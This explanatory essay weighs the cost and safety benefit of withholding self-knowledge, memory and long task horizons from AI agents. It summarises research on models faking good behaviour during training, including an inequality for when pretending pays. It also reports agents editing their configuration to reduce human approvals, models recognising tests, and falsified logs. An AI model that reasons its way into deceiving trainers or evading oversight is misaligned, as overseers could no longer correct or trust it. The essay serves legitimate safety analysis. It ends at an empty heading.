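# The cost of withholding self-knowledge, memory and long task horizons from AI models

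## Self-knowledge, memory and long horizons: what would be withheld and why

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the goals that their developers and users intend. Much of this work is oversight, in which people and software monitor a system, test it, and correct it through further training. Oversight is harder when a system knows a good deal about its own situation, including how its developer trains and tests it, when it carries memories from one session to the next, or when it works for hours unobserved. Some alignment researchers propose that developers temporarily withhold these three capabilities, but customers want all of them.

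Suppose an engineer asks a coding agent to move a company's billing service from an old database to a new one, which would take a good programmer about two days. The agent is a language model with access to the company's source code, a command line and automated tests. If it has self-knowledge, memory and a long task horizon, it checks which commands it may run, finds that it can read the live database but not write to it, and plans around that. It keeps a file listing what it has finished. It has a note from last month that this team wants changes in small pieces. It works through the evening, and the engineer reviews the result in the morning.

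Without knowledge of its situation, the same agent writes instructions for a tool it does not have, or picks a version of the database software that went out of support last year, because it does not know the date. Without memory, it starts every session without knowing the house rules, and the engineer has to explain them again. If it cannot keep notes during the job, it may redo work that it finished an hour ago. Without long horizons, it moves one table and waits for approval, so the engineer spends the evening approving each step.

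Another version of this agent has information about its tools, its permissions and the date, but not about which company trained it, how it was trained, or whether anyone reads its logs. The engineer might never notice the difference.

### The kinds

*Self-knowledge* is what a model knows about itself, its surroundings, and the people and systems that train, test and watch it. The literature mostly calls this "situational awareness", a term that is easily confused with consciousness. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) uses the term for the skill of identifying which facts apply to oneself and using them, which researchers can test by observing behaviour. This skill comes in degrees. *Without specific countermeasures* (Ajeya Cotra, 2022) gives examples ranging from a video-game character that shows no sign of knowing about a world outside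 the game, to a dog that has learned to steal food when nobody is looking, to a young lawyer who knows that drinking habits after work affect who makes partner.

Two kinds of self-knowledge matter here. *Working context* is what a model needs to know for a task: its tools, permissions, files, the date and the remaining budget. *Oversight knowledge* is what it knows about its training, evaluation and monitoring. The billing job needs working context but does not seem to need oversight knowledge.

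Ordinary working context and knowledge about oversight can sit in the same configuration file. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues built tests in which an agent runs on a user's computer and can edit its own configuration file. In one test, the agent has to find and raise the file's limit on how much text it can write at a time to finish a longer task. In another, it succeeds by changing the setting for how often a person must approve its next action. The output limit is ordinary working context, but the frequency of human review is oversight knowledge of the most sensitive sort, so a developer who wants to supply the first and hide the second has to separate them on purpose.

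*Memory* also divides into three kinds by where the information goes. *Task notes* are what a system writes during one job and can discard afterwards, like the list of finished tables. *User memory* is information about one user or project that carries over from one session to the next, like the rule about small changes. *Shared memory* passes between users, or between separately running copies of a model. For example, the agent might record a trick for speeding up database transfers, and a copy working for a different company might read it the next day. With each kind, information lasts longer or spreads further than with the one before, so an overseer has more to read.

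"Long horizon" covers three different lengths, and arguments about it go wrong when people swap one for another:

- *Task horizon* is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. The billing job is a two-day task whoever does it.
- *Run length* is the clock time a system works before it stops or a person steps in. The agent might finish its two-day task in one evening.
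- A *training episode* is the stretch of behaviour over which one reward is computed in reinforcement learning, the kind of training that strengthens whatever behaviour scores well.

A developer can shorten any one of these without shortening the others. For instance, short episodes don't guarantee a short task horizon. Ngo and colleagues note that models that learn a procedure on short problems often apply it to longer ones.

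Short episodes also don't guarantee short-sighted goals. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AI systems will fake good behaviour during training, separates what developers call an episode from the period that training pushes a model to optimise over. He discusses a 2020 experiment by Krueger and colleagues in which an agent chooses each day between one point for itself and ten points for the next day's agent. An agent trained to optimise each day separately would always take the one point, and some simple learning methods do produce that behaviour. With another method, Carlsmith reports, two of the five agents shown learned to give the points away almost 90% of the time, although the method was supposed to ignore rewards from later days. A developer who promises short episodes therefore has to examine the training algorithm as well as the stated episode length.

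### How the three could add up to deception

The worry is that a system might act well while it expects people to check, so that it can do something else later.

Cotra gave an early full statement of the argument in July 2022, in a story about a company that trains a single model on human feedback across many tasks. The model comes to understand its training, including its graders' blind spots, and it can earn the most reward by looking honest and obedient while misleading the graders wherever that scores better. She called this "playing the training game", and argued that the same strategy would favour seizing control once many copies were at work in the world and human control had loosened.

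Ngo and colleagues put the argument in machine learning terms the same year. If a model has learned a wrong, far-reaching goal and understands its training, it has two reasons to score well: people will trust and deploy it, and training will not change its goal. Training then reinforces that goal because it led to the good scores.

Carlsmith's "schemer" must understand that it is a model in training, care about what happens after the episode ends, and conclude that scoring well now will get it or other AIs more power later. He put the probability of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed, self-aware model that is somewhat better than humans and that developers train by standard methods on long real-world tasks. He described this estimate as "pulling a number from my gut".

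The step on which everything turns is why training fails to remove the wrong goal. Ngo and colleagues contrast a short-sighted model with a far-sighted one, and a little arithmetic makes the contrast exact. Suppose the model's own goal gives it one point for every step on which it does what it wants, and nothing for a step on which it does what its trainers want. Training has $T$ steps left. If the model does what it wants during training, correction wipes out the goal after $k$ steps. The goal reaches $H$ steps into the future. Acting openly earns $k$ points. Behaving well until training ends, and doing as it likes from then on, earns $H - T$ points, or nothing if $H$ is smaller than $T$. Pretending pays when

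$$H - T > k.$$

Suppose a model has a goal its trainers would correct, training has 100 steps left, and correction takes 5. If the model cares only about the next 10 steps, acting openly lets it pursue its goal for 5 steps and pretending gives it none, so it acts openly and training corrects it. If it cares about the next 1,000 steps, pretending gives it 900 steps after training ends, compared with 5 for acting openly, so it pretends and its trainers see perfect behaviour.

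Long-reaching goals enter through $H$. Self-knowledge matters because a model can act on the inequality only if it has some idea that training is going on, that training changes goals, and that training will end. Memory does not appear, because the goal is stored in the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and every fresh copy can work out the same plan from scratch. Carlsmith's requirements don't include memory either.

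The case against lasting memory is separate and newer. Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* considers a system that behaves well, or schemes only occasionally, when deployment begins. Updates to its long-term memory could then make it scheme consistently without further training. Seth Herd, in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, claims that add-on memory systems already work well enough to create new alignment problems once developers combine them with competent agents. Memory also matters for any plan that depends on facts a model could learn only on the job, such as which logs nobody reads. These concerns apply much more to user memory and shared memory than to a list of finished tables that is deleted when the job ends.

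### Whether deception really needs them

These ingredients are less essential than the argument so far suggests. Carlsmith himself doubts that much self-knowledge is necessary. A model could reason that, whoever it is and whatever year it is, it will probably do better by scoring well now and getting more power later. It wouldn't need to know its server address or the name of its laboratory to do so.

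A model doesn't need long-term goals to fake good behaviour either. One that cares only about its reward in the current episode can do this to earn that reward, and the longer the episode, the less it differs from a schemer. In Carlsmith's example of a month-long episode, such a model would have a reason to join an attempt to seize the reward process if the attempt paid off within the month. He adds that the most important systems may turn out to be agents that get their goals from a user's instructions rather than from training, and these could also hide what they are doing.

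Cruder deception doesn't require self-knowledge, memory or long horizons. Ngo and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that was trained with human feedback to grab a ball. It instead learned to put its claw between the camera and the ball, so that it looked to graders as if it were grasping the ball. It could have learned this without knowing about the graders.

Earlier work agrees that severe harm from scheming requires some self-knowledge, but disagrees over how much and what type. Phuong and colleagues take a middle position. They think a basic level is enough when combined with an ability to evade oversight that matches the top 5% of people. When they tested models from 2025 and earlier, among them Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o1, they counted three of eleven self-knowledge challenges as passed, meaning success in more than 20% of 50 attempts. Those models are now old, so the scores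 are weak evidence about current systems. The structure of the argument is less dated, since it treats lack of self-knowledge as one of two barriers, either of which would be enough to prevent severe harm.

Withholding self-knowledge, memory and long task horizons would mainly guard against long-term, strategic deception. It would do much less to stop a system from gaming its graders within a single task, and that alone is a reason to ask what would be lost by withholding them.

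### Where a developer can apply the restriction, and for how long

A developer can withhold a capability in training, so that the model never acquires it, or in the product, by leaving something out of the software around the model. It can also offer the capability but keep it off by default until a user asks for it.

| | In training | In the product | By default setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-knowledge | Leave descriptions of the developer's tests and monitors out of the training data | Tell the agent its tools and the date, and nothing about monitoring | Share account details only when the user opts in |
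| Memory | Don't train the model to write and use lasting notes | Provide no store that outlasts a session | Ship the store switched off |
| Long horizon | Use only short episodes | End every run after a fixed time | Ask for approval every few steps unless the user turns this off |

A restriction imposed in training affects every product built on the model, and reversing it requires retraining. Withholding self-knowledge this way is also difficult. Ngo and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether various news articles could have been part of its training data, and it classified them all correctly. When they removed the explicit dates, it still found cues, such as a person who had held a different job when it was trained. Carlsmith expects withholding self-knowledge to become harder, because a more capable model can infer more of what its developer left out.

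Product restrictions are easy to reverse, and they are more effective for memory because the memory store sits outside the model. But they apply only to the developer's own product, so a customer who rents the model alone can attach a memory system to it. Leaving a capability off by default sacrifices the least usefulness, because the users who most need it turn it on. This also means it protects least where the work is longest and most valuable.

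The proposal is to delay these capabilities so that developers have time to find bad goals and train them out before a model understands its situation. Carlsmith argues that until a model understands its training, training penalises a long-term goal whenever that goal reduces reward in the episode. In the arithmetic above, the model acts openly because it does not know that it should wait. Once it understands its situation, the same goal gives it a reason to behave well, and developers can no longer detect the goal from its behaviour in training. Delay doesn't address every bad goal, because some can arise after the model gains self-knowledge, which Carlsmith treats as a separate path to scheming.

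A second argument for delay is that it gives overseers time to improve their supervision. EleutherAI's *dynamical models of ai governability* describes stories of deceptive AI as races, in which developers need AI help to keep their supervision up to date and lose that help if they fall behind. On this view, the extra time helps only if overseers use it, for example to build better monitors or tools for reading a model's internal computation. A restriction could then end once those monitors or tools work.

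Whether anyone would wait that long depends on how much they would lose by waiting, and early writers disagree about this. Cotra expected developers to teach their models about their situation because it makes them better assistants, and thought that hiding everything would "dramatically curtail" a model's economic value. Carlsmith agrees about personal assistants, since a robot butler has to know where its body is, what time it is and what it can do. But he thinks coding, and perhaps much safety research, might require less awareness. Both could be right, since Cotra is talking about removing every clue and Carlsmith about withholding particular forms of awareness for particular jobs.

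The remaining questions are how much usefulness and revenue a developer loses from each kind of restriction (its "alignment tax"), and whether a developer whose rivals sell the unrestricted version would keep accepting that loss.

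## How to measure the cost of a restriction

The idea that safe AI takes longer to build is older than the phrase "alignment tax". In *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, Yudkowsky (2017) argued that an aligned system needs extra code and testing, and that its builders cannot do everything the fastest way. He expected a careful project to take at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever was less, than one that cut every corner. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, used the phrase "alignment tax" in a 2019 talk. The Alignment Newsletter summarized his definition as the cost of insisting on deploying only aligned AI. Christiano proposed either persuading or binding developers to accept this tax, or doing research to reduce it.

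In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic measured one such tax. They placed 14 invented conversations, each with a polite and accurate assistant, before the test questions and compared scores with and without them. On two sets of Python problems, the smaller models did worse with the conversations, but the models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did noticeably better, so their tax was negative. On Lambada, a language test, models of every size did slightly worse. Changes in question formatting moved the Lambada scores much more than the conversations did, which suggests that benchmark noise can easily hide a small tax. Askell and her co-authors also warned that heavier interventions might reduce performance more.

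*Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, a 2022 essay by Jan Leike, who then led alignment work at OpenAI, divides the cost of aligning a model into three kinds. A performance tax is the ability a model loses relative to an unaligned one. Development taxes are the researchers' time, the computing and the payments for human feedback. A time-to-deployment tax is the time it takes to make a raw model aligned enough to release. Leike guessed that InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, cost 5–20% as much to develop as GPT-3, and he put the delay at about nine months for GPT-3 and three months once the tools existed.

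Withholding a capability fits this scheme imperfectly. A developer that leaves out a memory store spends less on development and ships sooner, so the tax is almost entirely a performance tax. Withholding also doesn't make a model want the right things, which is what Christiano meant by alignment, so "tax" applies only in the looser sense of what a developer gives up by choosing the safer version.

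### The narrower meaning in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers mostly use "alignment tax" or "safety tax" more narrowly, for the damage that safety training does to abilities a model already had. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) describes how reinforcement learning from human feedback can make a model forget what it learned in its original training on text. It recommends averaging the model's weights from before and after the feedback training. In *Safety Tax* (2025), training two reasoning models to refuse harmful requests cut each model's reasoning accuracy by about 15 percentage points. But *Alignment for Honesty* (2023) reports that training a model to decline questions it could not answer lowered its average helpfulness rating only from 5.56 to 5.54 out of 10.

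*SAVeR²* (2026) gives this meaning a formula. If $\theta_0$ stands for the model's weights before safety training, $\theta$ for the weights afterwards, and $\mathcal{J}_r$ for reasoning performance, the change is

$$\Delta_r = \mathcal{J}_r(\theta) - \mathcal{J}_r(\theta_0),$$

and the tax is the size of the drop when $\Delta_r$ is negative.

Most of the restrictions discussed here cost nothing by this definition. A developer that switches off memory in its product doesn't change the weights, so $\theta$ equals $\theta_0$ and the tax is zero, even if users complain. The definition also fails for a restriction imposed early in training. If a developer removes descriptions of its monitoring from the training data, there is no earlier, unrestricted model to compare against, and the developer would have to train a second model on the full data to measure the cost.

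### Fractional loss

A formula that covers these cases has to compare whole systems, software included. Let $U$ be usefulness, measured in whatever unit suits the job, such as tasks completed or hours saved. The fractional loss from a restriction is

$$L = 1 - \frac{U_{\text{restricted}}}{U_{\text{unrestricted}}}.$$

Suppose an agent finishes 50 of 100 database jobs with full access to its surroundings and 40 without it. The relative loss is $1 - 40/50$, or 20%, although the success rate fell by only 10 percentage points. A fall from 90 to 80 would be a relative loss of 11%. Papers that report only the percentage-point drop therefore understate losses on hard tasks, where the starting rate is low.

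Leike proposed measuring the loss in extra computing instead. If the safer model needs $T$ percent more computing when it runs to match the other's performance, the tax is $T$ percent. A model that must always produce two answers and keep the better one has a tax of 100%. He gave a figure of 40% for his second example, four answers on a tenth of all tasks, but three additional answers on a tenth of the tasks add only 30%. The two measures are directly related when computing is the only expense. A tax of $T$, written as a fraction, then lowers the work done per dollar by $T/(1+T)$, so a 100% tax is a 50% loss and a 10% tax is a loss of about 9%.

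Leike's measure suits a model that reasons slightly worse, because extra attempts can make up the difference, but it works badly for a model that lacks information. The billing agent from the previous section could write a hundred versions of its database change without learning that this team wants small changes. An engineer has to tell it, and the time that takes also belongs in $U$.

### Converting a loss into months

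Developers often think of their position as a lead over rivals in months, so it helps to express a loss that way. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines dozens of benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which GPT-5 scores 150. It finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. A separate Epoch AI analysis gives about 15 points a year since April 2024, up from about 8 before that. The conversion is

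$$\text{months lost} = 12 \times \frac{\text{points lost}}{\text{points gained per year}}.$$

A hypothetical restriction that lowers a model's score by 3 points sets the developer back about two and a half months at the newer rate of progress, 14 to 15 points a year, and four and a half months at the older rate of 8 points a year. When progress is faster, a given loss in points therefore equals a shorter delay, and a given delay equals a larger loss in points. A four-month delay is a loss of under 3 points at the older rate and about 5 points at the newer one.

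Two and a half months can be compared with the lag of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by four months on average. By this measure, the hypothetical restriction seems to have a large effect, because two and a half months is more than 60% of a closed developer's lead over free alternatives.

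But this comparison mixes two measures, the lag in months and the gap in points. Epoch also puts the average gap at 8 points, which the formula converts to six or seven months. Its earlier estimate had the same mismatch, with a measured lag of three months and a gap of about 7 points. Part of the explanation is probably that progress comes in jumps. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) counts the lag as the time since any closed model first reached the open model's score, so a jump by the best closed model immediately widens the gap in points without changing the lag. On its index, the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June 2026, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model was already at 60.

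Comparing points with points avoids the problem. Three points are three-eighths of an 8-point lead, or about a month and a half of the four-month lag. The hypothetical restriction would reduce the developer's lead by somewhere between one and a half and two and a half months, and leave it ahead of the open models on average.

Even the average lead is a rough guide, because the lead varies by capability. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, open models trail by six to seven months in cyber capabilities and by about seven in reasoning about photos of furniture assembly. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of AI safety research priorities by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, gives a range of 3 to 12 months depending on the capability. A restriction that hurts coding agents therefore has to be compared with the developer's lead in coding.

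The conversion also treats a restricted model as if it were an older one. An older model is somewhat worse at almost everything, but a model without user memory is much worse only at tasks that depend on earlier work and as good as before at most others, so it doesn't match a model from any earlier date.

### Why benchmarks understate the loss

For a typical benchmark question, the test designers write out the problem, attach the files, list the tools and explain how to call them. This supplies the working context that a restriction on self-knowledge might withhold. Each question also starts from nothing, so notes from an earlier session could not help. If a developer ran the billing agent on such a benchmark with its user memory switched off, the score would not change and the index would show no loss in points or months, even though the same agent would break the house rules every morning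 at the customer's office.

There are exceptions. The output-limit test by Phuong and colleagues depends on what the agent can learn about its surroundings, and tests built from long tasks would show the effect of a shorter task horizon. But the long-task tests would still not measure the cost of frequent approvals if nobody has to stay available to approve the agent's actions.

Benchmarks can also show a loss where users see an improvement. Leike reports that early versions of InstructGPT scored worse than the raw model on some question-answering and translation benchmarks. Most of OpenAI's customers nonetheless preferred InstructGPT to raw models of similar size, and human evaluators preferred even a version with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion. Leike called the quality that the benchmarks missed "usability". Since benchmark scores differed so sharply from users' judgments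 of a change that made models easier to use, there is little reason to trust the scores for a change that makes them harder to use. Bengio and colleagues list benchmarks that better reflect real-world reliability among the research priorities for AI agents.

A better measurement would randomly assign real jobs to the same agent with and without the restriction, and count the time people spend as well as the agent's output. Few published figures come from trials like that, so estimates often have to rely on benchmark differences instead.

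### Averages and valuable work

Even a fair trial can mislead if it weights every task equally. Suppose a customer gives an agent 90 short jobs worth \$10 each and 10 long ones worth \$500 each, and the unrestricted agent completes them all. A restriction then halves the agent's success rate on the long jobs without affecting the short ones. The agent still completes 95 of the 100 jobs, a loss of 5%, but the value of its completed work falls from \$5,900 to \$3,400, a loss of 42%.

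The gap between those two numbers matters most for long horizons and memory, because these help most on large jobs. It matters less for a restriction that harms all jobs about equally, such as one that leaves the model with a slightly outdated sense of the date. A customer who leaves because of the long jobs may take the short ones elsewhere too, and the developer would then lose the whole \$5,900.

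### When users put back what the developer withheld

An engineer whose agent forgets the team's rules between sessions will soon keep them in a text file and paste it into every session. The measured loss then falls to the few minutes this takes. The safety gain falls too, since the information now reaches the model regardless of the policy of the model's developer. If the file sits on the customer's own computer, the developer may see less of it than it would of a built-in memory.

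Anyone weighing a restriction should measure its cost and its safety benefit under the same conditions, because users' workarounds can reduce both. Accounting for workarounds only when estimating the cost makes the restriction look better than it is, and accounting for them only when estimating the safety benefit makes it look worse.

A user can give the agent working context that was withheld, such as today's date, the names of its tools and what happened last week. The user usually can't tell it how the developer trained the model or whether anyone reads its logs, because the user doesn't know. Withholding knowledge about training and oversight could therefore keep more of its effect than withholding working context, although a capable model may infer some of that knowledge unaided.

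### Product, research and unilateral costs

The *product cost* is what the developer, rather than the user, loses through lower prices or fewer sales when its product does less for users. Even a monopolist bears this cost because, as Leike notes, a weaker model is worth less to customers whether or not they have an alternative.

The *research cost* arises because AI developers use their own models to build the next ones. A product restriction need not apply to internal use, but if it does, the loss grows over time. Suppose it slows the developer's progress by a tenth. At 14 points a year, that is 1.4 points lost each year, so after a little over two years the total exceeds the one-time loss of 3 points in the earlier example. The developer could avoid this by selling the restricted version and using the full one internally, but then the restriction would not protect its own code and security.

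Leike thinks a tenfold or even hundredfold performance tax could be acceptable for AI-run alignment research, since the research isn't competing for customers, provided that the tax doesn't grow with each generation of models. In his example, the computing for this research comes to 1% of a new system's development cost, so a 1,000% tax would raise it only to 11%.

The *unilateral cost* is what a restriction costs a developer whose rivals don't adopt it. If every developer withheld lasting memory, customers would be worse off but would have no reason to switch. If only one did, a modest difference in usefulness could cause a large difference in sales. Leike suggests that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive, because customers who use models through an API can easily switch suppliers. His example is OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with stricter safety limits than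 its competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and was less widely adopted. He notes that this is only a correlation, since the products differed in other ways.

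## What products lose when models know less about their tools and situation

How much a product loses when a model has less self-knowledge depends on which facts the developer withholds. Researchers have measured the value of facts about tools, project rules, dates and budgets by running the same agent with and without them. The main experiments on facts about training and monitoring have measured safety rather than usefulness, so estimates of the commercial value of those facts rely on indirect evidence.

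### Identity and limits

A model that knows its name, its maker and the date its training data ends can answer customers' questions about them. An agent that knows the end date can also recognize that the database version it thinks is current may be out of date. Nobody seems to have measured what a product loses without these facts. The loss is probably small, because a developer can state all three in one line of the instructions.

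Models gain more from knowing their resource limits. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave web-search agents up to 100 searches and 100 page visits per question. One version of each agent also saw, after every search or visit, how many it had used and how many it had left. This count raised accuracy by 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points in all nine comparisons (three models, each on three sets of hard research questions). Accuracy was low without it, so by the formula for fractional loss, hiding the count would lose between 4% and 15% of the correct answers. These figures are rough because some of the gains are no larger than the variation between runs, and the agents with the count also received a short guide to using their searches and visits at each budget level.

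The count also saved money. With it, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 12.8% of one question set correctly on an allowance of 10, at 6.8 cents a question. Without it, the model needed the full allowance of 100 to reach 12.6%, at 9.9 cents a question.

Models that know their budget don't necessarily keep to it. In *To Call or Not to Call* (2026), most models made fewer tool calls when each call cost more, but they systematically overspent, and some broke the limit even when a call cost over \$50. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five leading agents could estimate at each step how much more budget they would need, and warn when they were unlikely to finish. Stronger agents were only somewhat better at this (correlation about 0.35), although training could improve the skill. Accurate knowledge of limits would therefore probably be more useful to a model trained to use it than current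 measurements suggest.

Inaccurate knowledge of its situation can make a model work worse. Anthropic's documentation says Claude Sonnet 4.5 can track how much room is left in its context window, the amount of text a model can process at once. *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025), by Cognition, the maker of the coding agent Devin, reports that the model took shortcuts or left tasks unfinished because it underestimated the remaining room. Cognition's most effective trick was to give the model a false impression of ample space by switching on a window of one million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) but stopping at 200,000. Anthropic's documentation instead recommends telling the model a fact it lacks, that the software around it compresses old text automatically, so it has no reason to stop early.

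A product is also safer when its model knows its own limits. If the billing agent doesn't know that it lacks write access to the live database, it may report that the migration is finished when it has only changed a copy. A model can reliably decline a job, or warn that it will run out of budget, only if it knows what it can do. The honesty training described earlier, which taught a model to decline questions it could not answer, caused almost no loss of helpfulness. A developer that withheld this kind of self-knowledge would give up a safety benefit that it could have had with little loss of helpfulness.

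### Tool descriptions

Tool descriptions are the clearest case of working context, because an agent can't call a tool that it doesn't know exists. But they take up a lot of space. In an example from Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025), the descriptions of 58 tools from five common workplace services fill about 55,000 tokens before the user types anything. Anthropic had seen tool descriptions take up 134,000 tokens. Models also make mistakes with long lists, such as choosing the wrong one of two similarly named tools.

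Anthropic's remedy is to give the model a search tool and load other tool descriptions only when a search finds them. In its example, this cut the initial context from about 77,000 tokens to 8,700. In Anthropic's internal tests with large tool collections, accuracy rose from 49% to 74% for Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for Opus 4.5. With every description loaded in advance, then, Opus 4 missed about a third of the successes it achieved with search, and Opus 4.5 missed about a tenth. Anthropic sells this feature and did not publish the test tasks, so the figures are better evidence of the direction of the effect than of its size. It also expects less benefit for agents with fewer than ten tools.

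The search tool improved the product by showing the agent only the tool descriptions relevant to its task, and the agent can still find any other description with one search. If Anthropic had deleted the descriptions, the agent could not have done any job that needed those tools. A policy of "less self-knowledge" could mean either approach.

Models use tools better when they get the right information. When Anthropic lengthened its tool descriptions with sample calls, accuracy on complicated tool settings rose from 72% to 90%. Anthropic also let models write scripts that process data without loading it into the context window. For example, a script can read more than 2,000 expense lines to find which employees overspent their travel budget, and the model receives only the two or three names. Using scripts cut token use by 37% on complex research tasks and raised accuracy on one retrieval test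 from 25.6% to 28.5%.

Loading on demand also appeals to developers worried about oversight. Each search leaves a record of what the agent looked for, and the developer decides what the library contains. For example, the developer can include a description of a database tool but leave out the monitor that reads the tool's logs.

### Project rules and dates

Many software teams keep an instruction file, often called AGENTS.md, that tells coding agents how a project is organised and what conventions it follows. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) compared four agents with and without these files on 138 tasks from 12 projects. Files written by the projects' developers raised the success rate by 2.4% on average, a difference chance could easily produce, and raised the cost of running the agents by up to 19%. Files the agents generated themselves lowered success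 slightly and raised costs by 20% or more. The agents did follow the instructions. For instance, they used the package manager uv an average of 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. Following the instructions led them to test and explore more, but they did not solve noticeably more tasks.

Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, repeated the comparison with newer versions of Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and added a condition in which agents could look up project notes on demand. Claude Code solved 53% of its tasks without any project information and 56% with either kind. Codex solved 59% without it, 57% with the file always present and 53% with notes on demand. The study was small, with at most 17 tasks per agent, and Khatri estimated that it would have missed even a 30-point effect more than 40% of the time. The near misses,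 in which an agent failed only a few tests, are more informative. In these, Khatri found that the agents lacked skill rather than facts about the project. For example, one agent built an entire optimisation correctly except for a bug.

One project's file did contain a time-saving warning that the full set of tests takes more than 20 minutes. Without the warning, Claude Code kept running the full set and averaged 2,689 seconds per task, compared with 2,066 seconds with it. Khatri treats this result as exploratory because it came from a later analysis, not from the measures chosen in advance. It also rests on only five tasks.

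Like other benchmarks, both studies probably understate the value of project rules, because their tests check whether the code works, not whether it follows the team's habits. The agents could also read the project's code, so much of the file's contents was already available to them. When an agent can find information for itself, withholding it does little harm and gives little protection.

Withholding information about time has also done little harm because models have made poor use of it. Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, tested 18 models on conversations in which the model had already looked something up and the user later returned to the subject. The model could answer from the earlier result or check again, and human annotators judged which was better. On a scale where guessing scores 50%, the best model scored just above 55% without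 timestamps, and none scored above 65% with them. Timestamps made most models check more often, whether or not a check was needed. A general reminder about elapsed time hardly helped, but further training greatly improved the small open models that received it. Hiding timestamps from these 2025 models would have done little harm, but it would do more harm to a model trained to use them.

### What products use oversight knowledge for

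Customers rarely need a model to know how its developer trains, tests or monitors it. There are exceptions, such as when a user asks whether anyone reads the conversation or a company wants an agent to maintain its monitoring software. The largest exception is inside AI companies, where agents that edit training code or build evaluations need this knowledge to do their work. Withholding it should therefore do little harm to products but could greatly hinder research.

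Hiding oversight could also change how safely a product behaves. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, studied this by making models more or less inclined to suspect a test. They wrote 2,587 pairs of harmful requests, with one version naming a plausible website or organisation and the other an obviously invented one. Another model then marked the passages where the tested model's reasoning raised the possibility of a test. They trained a simple classifier on the tested model's internal activity to distinguish these passages from ordinary reasoning about the task, and it was 93–95% accurate.

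The classifier identifies a direction in the model's internal activity that goes with suspecting a test. Abdelnabi and Salem edited the 800 rows of the model's weights best aligned with this direction, pushing them along it or against it. Before the edits, 18% of responses to held-out requests by QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, showed awareness of being evaluated. The edits cut this to under 1% or raised it to 58%, depending on the direction of the push.

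They then gave three models a document tool and 150 harmful tasks to carry out with it, such as forging a university transcript. The table shows how often the models complied when the request named a real institution.

| Model | Less suspicion of a test | Unedited | More suspicion of a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 28.8% | 36.2% | 56.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 41.8% | 20.1% | 22.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 9.4% | 12.0% | 27.5% |

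When the three models were made more suspicious that they were being tested, they all complied with harmful requests more often, though Qwen3 only slightly, perhaps because they treated the request as an exercise without consequences. Less suspicion made two of the models somewhat safer, but Qwen3 complied twice as often. Abdelnabi and Salem suggest that Qwen3's suspicion of a test had been suppressing harmful actions. The rates for invented institutions moved in the same directions. Making a model less aware of oversight could therefore lead it to refuse more harmful requests or fewer, and a developer would have to test each model to find out.

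Abdelnabi and Salem's "task execution" measure covers only harmful tasks. They didn't report how the edited models performed on ordinary work such as coding, so the experiment doesn't show how much usefulness, if any, models lose when their awareness is reduced.

Safety tests would also be easier to trust if models were less aware of their situation. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, could not rule out that Claude Sonnet 4.5's low deception rates were partly due to the model recognising the tests.

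### What models work out for themselves

A model may come to reason about its developer's tests and monitors even if the developer never mentions them. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), by Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya, examines one stage in the training of o3, a reasoning model OpenAI released in 2025. This stage came before any safety training and rewarded only performance on capability tasks. The researchers ran alignment evaluations, which test for behaviour such as lying or falsifying records, on versions of the model from different points in the stage. Over this stage, the share of responses in which the model's written reasoning recognised an alignment evaluation rose from 2% to 20.6%. On tests of engineering ability, the share stayed at zero.

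OpenAI uses "metagaming" for the broader habit of reasoning about graders, rewards or monitors that are not part of the scenario. Metagaming increased on both kinds of test. In one example, a model told not to use code in its calculations reasoned that someone inspecting the conversation would see the code run. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the trend, since metagaming also increased in a test where reasoning length stayed about the same. OpenAI thinks intensive training may favour metagaming because thinking about how a task will be scored helps a model score well on many kinds of task. It has also seen the increase in more recent training runs.

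A model may therefore still reason about oversight when its instructions don't mention it, and its guesses may be wrong. For example, OpenAI's models sometimes used the name "Redwood", after the safety organisation Redwood Research, for almost anything to do with evaluation. OpenAI warns that a model which wrongly concludes that nobody is monitoring it may misbehave. This seems to be a reason to tell models truthfully that monitoring exists while withholding the details of how it works.

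Later safety training did not reliably remove metagaming. In a test with an impossible coding task, it reduced metagaming only from 62.1% to 58.3% of responses. In a test that tempts the model to falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and falsification fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had stopped writing down its metagaming.

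Metagaming was much rarer in ordinary use. OpenAI confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of its staff's recent Codex conversations and about 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT's responses. These figures cover only reasoning that the models wrote down, but they suggest that models do most work without mentioning oversight.

### Removing the subject from training data

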